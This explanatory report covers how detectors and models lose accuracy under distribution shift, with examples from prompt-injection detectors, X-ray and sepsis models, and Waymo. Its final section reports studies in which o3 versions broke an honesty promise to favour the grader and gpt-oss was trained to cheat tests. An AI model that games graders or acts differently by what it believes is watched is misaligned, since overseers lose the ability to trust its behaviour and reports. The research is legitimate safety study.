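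Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight is 1.9 without dataset A, 2.2 without dataset B and 0.3 without dataset C. Dividing each of these by 2.0 gives ratios of 0.95, 1.1 and 0.15. The retention score is the lowest ratio, 0.15, which means most of the feature's weight depends on dataset C. If the lowest weight had been 1.6, the score would have been 0.8.

Fomin called features shortcuts if they scored below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For the Llama model, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

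A feature can score low without being an accident of data collection. If dataset C is the only one with instructions hidden in tool output, a feature that detects such instructions will also lose its weight when C is missing. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, the AUC on unseen datasets barely changed, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

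#### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies. One was to train the detector on a representation that a second network could not use to tell the datasets apart. Others were to give some prompts more weight, balance the labels or delete the shortcut features. The seven remedies' effects on unseen datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

The loss of 1.75 points came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Removing them raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. Fomin did not try every setting of these methods, so a better-tuned version might perform better.

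### Does leaving out a dataset overstate the loss?

Real prompts may resemble some of the training data, in which case a test on an entirely unfamiliar source underestimates the detector's accuracy. Suppose the accuracy is 94.5% on familiar kinds of prompt and 69.1% on unfamiliar ones, as for jayavibhav. If 70% of the prompts in use are familiar, the expected accuracy is 0.7 × 94.5% + 0.3 × 69.1%, or about 87%. A developer who trains on logs of the company's own traffic could expect accuracy closer to 94.5%. But people who want to evade a detector have a reason to send unfamiliar kinds of prompt, so the accuracy on malicious prompts may be lower than this average.

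The test can also overestimate performance, because a left-out dataset may closely resemble one of the others. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the probe detected 71.1% of their harmful requests, but only 44.6% when both were left out. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts, all harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset, so some supposedly unseen prompts were in the training data.

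Whether a detector works on a new dataset seems to depend more on the form of the inputs than on their source. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released detectors of prompt injection, setting each alarm threshold so that 1% of harmless inputs would trigger it. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of attacks from the official test half of BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code. Its training data had included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks from the test half. PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks from AgentDojo, which simulates the tools of an AI agent.

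The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the attacks. Liu searched five of its training datasets and found no AgentDojo attack templates, but those datasets did contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses. PIGuard allows a more direct comparison, because its training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside tool output, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. The comparison is rough because nine instructions is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on the wording helped.

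Testing on a left-out dataset therefore overstates the loss in use if real inputs are more like the training data than that dataset is, and understates it if they are less like the training data.

Map-makers have a similar problem when they predict, for example, rainfall between weather stations. A random split puts test points right next to training points, which makes the map look more accurate than it is. Leaving out a whole region may test predictions much further from any station than the map needs. One solution, described in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023), is to choose test points whose distances from the training points match those of the places on the map. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) instead gives more weight to test cases that resemble the intended use. Developers of a prompt detector could do either with a sample of real traffic,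 although distance between prompts is only a rough guide to how much performance will fall.

Without such a sample, they can still follow the advice of *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, to decide first what will be new when the model is used and then split the data to match. If a detector will screen new messages from existing customers, a random split of those customers' messages may be adequate. If it will serve new customers, the split should keep all messages from the test customers out of the training data. If the concern is new types of attack, the split should keep every example of the tested types out of the training data.

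### Choosing the final model

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep one. Their rule for choosing it can matter more than the training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed this for image classifiers that train on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and then face an unfamiliar one, such as sketches. They compared plain training with eight other methods, most of them designed for such shifts, on seven datasets. For each method they applied three selection rules:

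| Keep the version with the best accuracy on | Plain training | Range across all nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5–67.2% |
| Training domains, each left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.1–64.7% |
| Spare images from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.2–69.4% |

When all methods used the same rule, none beat plain training by more than about a point. But every method scored higher under the third rule than any method did under the first. A researcher who used the third rule for a new method and the first for its competitors would therefore report an improvement that came from the rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third rule a valid way to run a benchmark, because it uses answers from the test domain.

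Most of the variation in scores between the rules comes from one artificial dataset, in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label differently in each domain. Plain training scored 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5% on this dataset under the three rules. Without it, the averages would be 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%, a range of two points instead of five. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter most when a shortcut, such as colour, stops working in the new domain.

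Fomin's comparison across models has a mild form of the same problem. For the three models other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose which layer's activations to use based on accuracy on the left-out datasets. This favours the leave-one-dataset-out scores, so the true gaps for those models may be slightly larger than reported.

#### A score that fell from 0.834 to 0.448

Validation scores on data from the training distribution can also be badly misleading about the model version they are used to select. PAN is a series of text analysis competitions, and one of its 2026 tasks was to judge whether an AI system's written reasoning was safe. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) reports that a classifier based on the language model XLM-RoBERTa had a macro F1 score of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 in the test. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and averages the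 results. Flipping a coin would score about 0.5 if the labels were evenly split.

The training texts were all in one language and were typically 8,000 to 12,000 characters long, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and were in more than 15 languages. In a related task at the same competition, Condrey found that some features relied on patterns that were missing from the test texts. For example, a "final answer" marker appeared in 93.6% of the training texts but in none of the test texts.

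| Approach | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rules for spotting refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

The two approaches with the best validation scores also had the best test scores, although in the opposite order. These figures do not support Condrey's description of the relationship between validation and test scores as inverse. Validation separated the stronger approaches from the weaker ones, but it greatly overestimated how well every approach would do on the test.

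Condrey's final entry scored 0.66 and came third. It combined several signals, including the answers to two simpler questions. Condrey used a Claude model to judge whether the user's request was harmful, and search patterns in 22 languages to check whether the text contained a refusal. Neither question depends much on the length or subject of the reasoning. The entry had the highest test score of the seven approaches that Condrey lists, so 0.66 is a somewhat optimistic estimate if Condrey used those scores to choose it.

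### Choosing the measure of correctness

For open-ended answers, researchers also have to decide what counts as correct. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. They scored each probe on how well it picked out the unreliable answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

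The same probe was evaluated with three measures of correctness. AlignScore uses a trained model to check whether an answer is consistent with a reference answer. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two share. The third measure is a language model's judgment of the answer. The table shows the probe's scores when its training data included the test dataset's own training examples and when it did not.

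| Measure of correctness | Short answers, included | Short answers, left out | Long answers, included | Long answers, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Language-model judge | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

On long answers, the three measures agree closely except when the dataset is unfamiliar. In that case, the probe keeps 42% of its score with the judge, 9% with AlignScore and none with ROUGE-L. The choice of measure could therefore determine whether a paper reports partial robustness or complete failure, although even the score with the judge, 0.14, is poor.

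A probe trained on one measure of correctness can also score poorly when tested on another. On long answers from a familiar dataset, a probe trained on the judge's ratings scored −0.08 when AlignScore determined correctness, while one trained on AlignScore scored 0.39.

Stacey and colleagues also tested larger shifts. On short answers, with AlignScore as the measure, the probe kept 73% of its score when they left one dataset out of a varied training mix, 56% when they trained it only on other tasks, and 41% when they trained it on a single different dataset for the same task. A test that leaves out one dataset can therefore miss failures that appear under a larger shift or with less varied training data. A much simpler method, which uses the probability the language model assigns to its own answer, needs no training data. It scored 0.57 on short answers in every setting, which was better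 than this probe on every unfamiliar dataset.

Results from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found no two papers that used the same combination of out-of-distribution datasets.

### Choosing data for the alarm level

Developers usually set a detector's alarm level on a sample of harmless prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set the alarm level of a jailbreak detector so that it would flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the language model it monitored. Setting the level on an equally small sample of real prompts gave a lower false-alarm rate, so the small size of the curated sample was not the cause of the extra false alarms.

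Setting the detector's threshold on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but the detector then missed more attacks. On Llama-2, the average share it caught across 12 types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. On Llama-3, it caught only 0.2% of attacks that add a specially chosen string of text to a harmful request, even though its AUC for those attacks was 0.918.

Even when a detector's AUC is high, a small change in its alarm threshold can greatly change the share of attacks it catches. For one type of attack on Llama-2, allowing 7.6% false alarms instead of 5.4% raised that share from 11.4% to 100%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share caught for each type of attack at a fixed, low false-alarm rate on realistic traffic.

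### Choosing the comparison model on the test answers

A safety router is a program that decides which of several language models should answer each request. Researchers test whether a router is worthwhile by comparing it with always using the single best model. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) point out in *False Floors* that the result depends on how researchers choose that model. If researchers choose the model that did best on the test requests, they are using information that nobody has when deploying a system.

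For example, suppose model A gives harmful answers to 20% of requests about weapons and 10% of requests about fraud, and model B has the opposite rates. A developer with data only on weapons would choose B, which then answers 20% of fraud requests harmfully, compared with 10% for A. A router that answers 15% of fraud requests harmfully is better than the model the developer would have chosen but worse than the one chosen with hindsight.

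Bhatti and Vaddina measured this effect on 393 harmful requests in seven categories, using published results for 44 models. They tuned the router on some categories, tested it on others, and repeated this for different numbers of available models:

| Models available | Harm rate with router | Best model chosen on test categories | Best model chosen on training categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3% | 18.7% | 23.0% |
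| 5 | 13.9% | 6.5% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 8.2% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

The router does worse than the model chosen with hindsight in every row and better than the one chosen on training data. The second result is weak evidence for routing, because the median difference was zero. In most cases the router sent every request to the model the developer would have chosen anyway.

The type of split affects how much choosing the comparison model on the test answers lowers its harm rate. When Bhatti and Vaddina divided the requests at random, the reduction was only 0.3 to 3.0 points, because the best model on the training data was usually close to the best on the test data. When they left whole categories out of the training data, the reduction was 4.5 to 11.3 points.

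These sizes depend on the data. The figure of 11.3 points for all 44 models is based on treating an answer as harmful if either of two automated judges flagged it, and it falls to 1.2 points with one of the judges alone. With two models available, the difference between the two kinds of split was 4.1 points, but only 1.1 without the copyright requests. Three of seven safety datasets met the criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance for a larger effect when whole groups were left out. In three of the other four, some models had given no harmful answers, which left little room for improvement with hindsight.

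## Losses in medicine and driving

In medicine, a dataset left out of training usually comes from a separate hospital, and researchers call testing a model there external validation. They compare its result with the result of internal validation, which tests the model on new patients from the training hospitals. The results can differ because the hospitals have different patients or equipment, or because they diagnose the disease differently.

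### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They used X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana only for testing. The table shows each model's AUC on each test set.

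| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, than within NIH (0.733) or within Mount Sinai (0.805). The apparent loss of 0.116 comes from comparing Indiana with the model's AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals together, which is the figure that needs explaining.

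The pooled test combined X-rays from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. AUC measures how often a model scores an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. In roughly three-quarters of these pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH, so a model that recognizes the hospital can rank them all correctly without examining the lungs. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. The shortcut was therefore available, much as dataset recognition was for Fomin's prompt detector.

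To test whether the shortcut also hurts performance at a new hospital, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. The internal rise is clear, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

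Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed to the difference between hospitals. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, since a Mount Sinai case was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Equipment matters mainly because it reveals where an image came from. For example, technicians place a metal marker in the corner of the image to show left and right, and its appearance varies between hospitals.

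The problem remains even when a network is trained and tested at a single hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' portable X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of scanner helped predict the diagnosis.

Training methods designed to carry over to new settings have not solved this either. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared seven such methods with ordinary training and found none consistently better on chest X-rays from four sites.

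### External validations in 2026

Recent results range from large losses to gains. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* (2026), a review of models that detect a tear in the body's main artery, describes one whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital and recovered to 0.74 after further training on local data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review of models for a cancer of the eye, describes one whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931. The reviewers suggest the two groups of patients may have differed in how often the disease progressed.

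A better score at a new hospital may also reflect better labels. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained two networks on the NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The first network's average AUC fell from 0.857 on the NIH X-rays to 0.824 at Stanford, across the eight findings labelled in both datasets. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, across the ten findings that could be compared. Software had extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, with some errors, while the Hanoi labels were the consensus of five radiologists. A correct answer counts as a mistake when the label is wrong, so the network may have been better than its NIH score indicated. The Hanoi set also contained only X-rays taken from back to front, while the other two mixed views.

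The losses were much larger at a fixed alarm level. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the network's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, fell from 42.4% at NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, where it flagged one of 121 cases. For an enlarged heart, it fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The AUC at Stanford was still above 0.82 for both findings, so the network ranked patients fairly well, but the alarm level tuned at NIH was wrong for Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues recommend retuning it on a local sample before use.

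*Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* (2026), a study of a common skin cancer, reports a milder loss. Sensitivity fell from 99.1% in the internal test to 80.7% at a hospital in the Netherlands, but the share of healthy slides that the model correctly cleared rose from 93.9% to 99.0%. The model flagged a smaller share of both cancerous and healthy slides there, which a lower threshold could partly correct. At a hospital in Helsinki, both figures were lower than in the internal test, at 87.8% and 92.3%, so a new threshold would help less.

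Doctors could look for these errors with a heatmap, an image that highlights the areas that most influenced the network, but heatmaps helped little in a test by Chapagai and colleagues. The test examined whether answers were more often correct when the heatmap was concentrated on the chest. Adding this information to the network's own confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUC. For one network in Hanoi it made detection worse, because the relation between heatmaps and correct answers was the reverse of that in the NIH data. Confidence alone was more useful. Keeping only the more confident half of that network's positive findings in Hanoi reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%.

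### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose medical records software serves about half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, which had not supplied training data. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

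The two evaluations measured different outcomes. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US public health agencies. Singh considers Epic's analysis less relevant to patients, but not wrong. The two definitions give some patients different labels based on the same records, so part of the gap is concept shift.

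In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much a model's measured performance depends on timing. They kept the hospital, model and definition of sepsis the same and changed only which risk scores counted. The first three rows of the table show their results, and the other rows come from two 2026 studies.

| Model version and hospitals | Scores that counted | AUC |
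|---|---|---|
| 1, Michigan | All, until discharge | 0.87 |
| 1, Michigan | Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| 1, Michigan | Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| 1, four health systems | Before the patient met the criteria | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2, four health systems | Before the patient met the criteria | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2, four health systems | Also before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.80–0.90 |
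| 2, Tufts | Highest score per hospitalization | 0.86 |
| 2, Tufts | Scores at each hour of the stay | 0.62 |

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record that the model uses. The model can then give a high score because the doctor is already worried, which is too late to help much. In 85% of the Michigan sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The model's scores from before the first sign of treatment were no better than chance.

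The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not isolate how much the model relied on doctors, because earlier scores also use fewer test results. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) add in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that the cut-off changes which patients and scores are compared, so the difference between two AUCs cannot be attributed to a single cause.

#### How much of the gap was due to the hospital?

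*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the model at four US health systems, using one definition of sepsis throughout. Version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 at one of them and 0.84 at another. The hospital alone can therefore change the AUC by 0.19, and the choice of scores changed it by 0.25 at Michigan. The original gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's was 0.13 to 0.20. Either cause could explain most or all of that gap, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. One could separate the two effects if both evaluations had used the same definition of sepsis and the same patients.

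Patient mix is a likely reason for the variation between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, reported by Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version of Epic's model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very sick patients have many abnormal results for other reasons, which makes sepsis harder to pick out.

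Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, did better than version 1 at all four health systems. Its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 is in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured, and it fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores generated after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. But each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so this tested the model on new patients at the same hospitals. It does not show how well the model would have worked there without tuning.

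Even after tuning, Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. The AUCs also exclude people who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable in the first hour without one. These people made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

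#### One score per patient or one per hour

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version 2 at the three Tufts hospitals near Boston. On the same 31,951 hospitalizations, they got an AUC of 0.86 by the usual method and 0.62 by another.

The usual method gives each hospitalization a single score. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This ignores any false alarms a sepsis patient set off earlier. Most patients without sepsis also went home within hours, so they had little time to set off false alarms. The other method compares patients at the same hour of their stay and checks who develops sepsis in the next eight hours. The first method gave about six false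 alerts for every true one, and the second gave about 24. The second is closer to how a nurse experiences the alarm, but its result depends on the time windows the researchers choose.

### When a patient uses the model

Trained professionals receive sepsis scores and X-ray readings in a fixed form. But in the trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public consulted a chatbot in their own words, and they named a relevant condition about 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone.

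The shift was in the interaction. The scenarios, diseases and right answers stayed the same, so a conventional external validation with new cases from another hospital would have missed the loss.

The models date from 2024, so measuring the loss with current chatbots would take a new trial with real users. The trial would also need a comparison group without a chatbot to show whether the chatbot helps or harms.

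### Waymo's average and its freeway failures

Comparison with the alternative is also central to judging driverless cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article of November 2026, reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This analysis measures real outcomes in use, and most of the medical models lack such a measurement.

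On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Reportedly, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued to operate on city streets.

Both facts can be true because an average gives little weight to rare conditions. Suppose a driverless car has 83% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary roads but ten times as many in some unusual condition that accounts for one mile in 1,000. If human drivers crash equally often in both, the car's overall rate relative to theirs is

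0.999 × 0.17 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.18,

which is still 82% fewer crashes. The dangerous condition changes the average by only one percentage point.

A record of 270 million miles would include 270,000 miles in that condition. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have about one over that distance, and the car would have about 11. Those 11 would stand out if the company recorded the condition separately, but they would be easy to miss in the total of roughly 194 crashes. For a condition that accounts for one mile in a million, the record would contain only 270 miles, too few to learn anything from crash counts, so the company would have to test such conditions deliberately.

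Waymo says the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not add to the injury-crash rate. But a car that ignores a closure may endanger road workers many times before it hits anyone, so regulators have reason to count such events separately from crashes.

The freeway pause keeps Waymo's cars out of a setting where they have failed, which brings the deployment distribution closer to the one its safety record covers. Hospitals can rarely respond to shift this way. They have to treat the patients who arrive, although they can switch off a model for some of them.

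#### What a comparison with human drivers must match

The 82% figure depends on which human drivers count as "comparable", and road type is one thing to match. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and drive equally far on each, for an average of 2.5. A robotaxi with two per million miles would appear 20% safer than the average human driver. But it would have half as many crashes as humans on the same roads if it drove only on city streets, and twice as many if it drove only on freeways.

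Comparisons of robotaxi and human crashes also need to adjust for place, time of day and weather. Analysts can re-weight the human crash records to match the robotaxi's mix of miles, just as developers re-weight a test to match use. This works only for recorded conditions in which both humans and robotaxis have driven enough miles.

Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers also have to cover the same events. Police records miss many minor human crashes, while a robotaxi's sensors can record every contact, so comparing all crashes would tend to make the robotaxi look worse than it is. Injury crashes are harder to overlook, so comparing those is fairer. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars without modern safety equipment. That average is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent if they replace typical trips, but a passenger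 choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver in a new car needs the crash rate for drivers like that one.

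## Why safety training can fail in settings it did not cover

The X-ray and sepsis models were less accurate at some new hospitals. A system can also stay fully competent in a new setting but do the wrong thing. This can happen when several rules of behaviour fit the training cases equally well and differ only in other cases, because good training results then don't show which rule the system learned.

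Suppose every dangerous request in a model's safety training is a chat message in English. The model can get a perfect score by learning to refuse all dangerous requests or by learning to refuse only those in English chats. If it learned the second rule, it may not refuse when a user writes in another language or when the request appears during an agent task.

### The coin at the end of the level

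Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries out actions and the ones that earn reward become more likely. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it pursued the wrong goal, running to the end of the level and usually not collecting the coin.

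Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent earns little reward in the new setting because it competently pursues something other than the intended goal. To separate this from plain incompetence, they compare two probabilities for the agent's recorded behaviour τ. One, p_agent(τ), is the average probability of that behaviour among agents that pursue some goal. The other, p_device(τ), is the average among programs that are not optimized for any goal. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and

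p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

An agent that blunders into obstacles at random would fail the second condition.

Behaviour alone may not reveal which goal the agent learned. "Move right" and "move to the wall" both fit the agent's behaviour in CoinRun, though further experiments favoured "move right". The agent also missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin were invisible, so it did not ignore the coin completely.

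The agent went for the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. An agent that always ran to the end would still have collected the coin in at least 98% of the training levels, for an average reward of at least 9.8 out of 10, so a small difference in reward was enough to favour the right goal. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them in the rest of the level too.

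Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. They then placed the cheese at varying positions within larger and larger regions around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

The length of training matters too. In the maze study *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the goal was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to head for the corner, passing through the goal if it could, and only later learned to go straight to the goal. A developer who stopped training too early would have ended up with an agent that headed for the corner, despite having varied data.

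### Following the grader

During RL, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. One rule that fits this training well is to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows this rule behaves the same as a model that follows the developers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the first kind of model a reward-seeker. They tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader:

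1. They generate thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each copy shows the behaviour.

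If R₁ is the rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it, and R₂ is the rate when the other authority prefers it, the measure is

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive Δ means that the model favors the grader's preference. The documents have to cover both authorities because a model that learned only the grader's preference might follow it for users' sake, inferring that they share it. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model was trained to please.

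Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
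|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers fine-tuned it on any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. Someone who tested only the copy with that belief would have seen a fairly honest model, although its honesty depended on the belief. The earlier version broke fewer promises after fine-tuning on either set of documents, possibly because both sets drew attention to honesty.

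The researchers also used 14 coding tests with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, though the amount varied by test. The balance between the other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

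These figures do not show how the released o3 behaves, because the tested versions had no safety training. They also cover only coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured one authority. But the results suggest that safety training could fail if developers penalize a reward-seeker for bad behaviour, because it may learn only that graders in that setting dislike the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from Schoen and colleagues, whose safety training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

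### Can varied training make this worse?

Moving the coin worked because the wrong rule then earned less reward. But a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward loses no reward when developers add more kinds of task, and varied training might even make such a model more likely.

The basic mechanism is that a trait spreads if it is correlated with reward, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. Biologists describe this with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

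change in the average trait = covariance of trait and success / average success.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If training reinforces each attempt in proportion to its success, the share of attempts with this reasoning changes each round by the covariance between the reasoning and success, divided by the average success rate. Here the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 and the average is 0.52, so the share rises by about 3 percentage points in one round. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this equation on a small artificial policy. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with the quality of the actions and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that appeared in none of the actions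 could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a formal framework, introduced by van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explain why. Each attempt at a task uses either a skill specific to that task or reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100,000 attempts. If there is only one kind of task, that could be enough practice for its specific skill. With 1,000 kinds, each specific skill gets at most 100 attempts, but practice at working out what one grader rewards may help with the other tasks.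 In the simulations, even very rare reward-seeking could become dominant if there were enough kinds of task.

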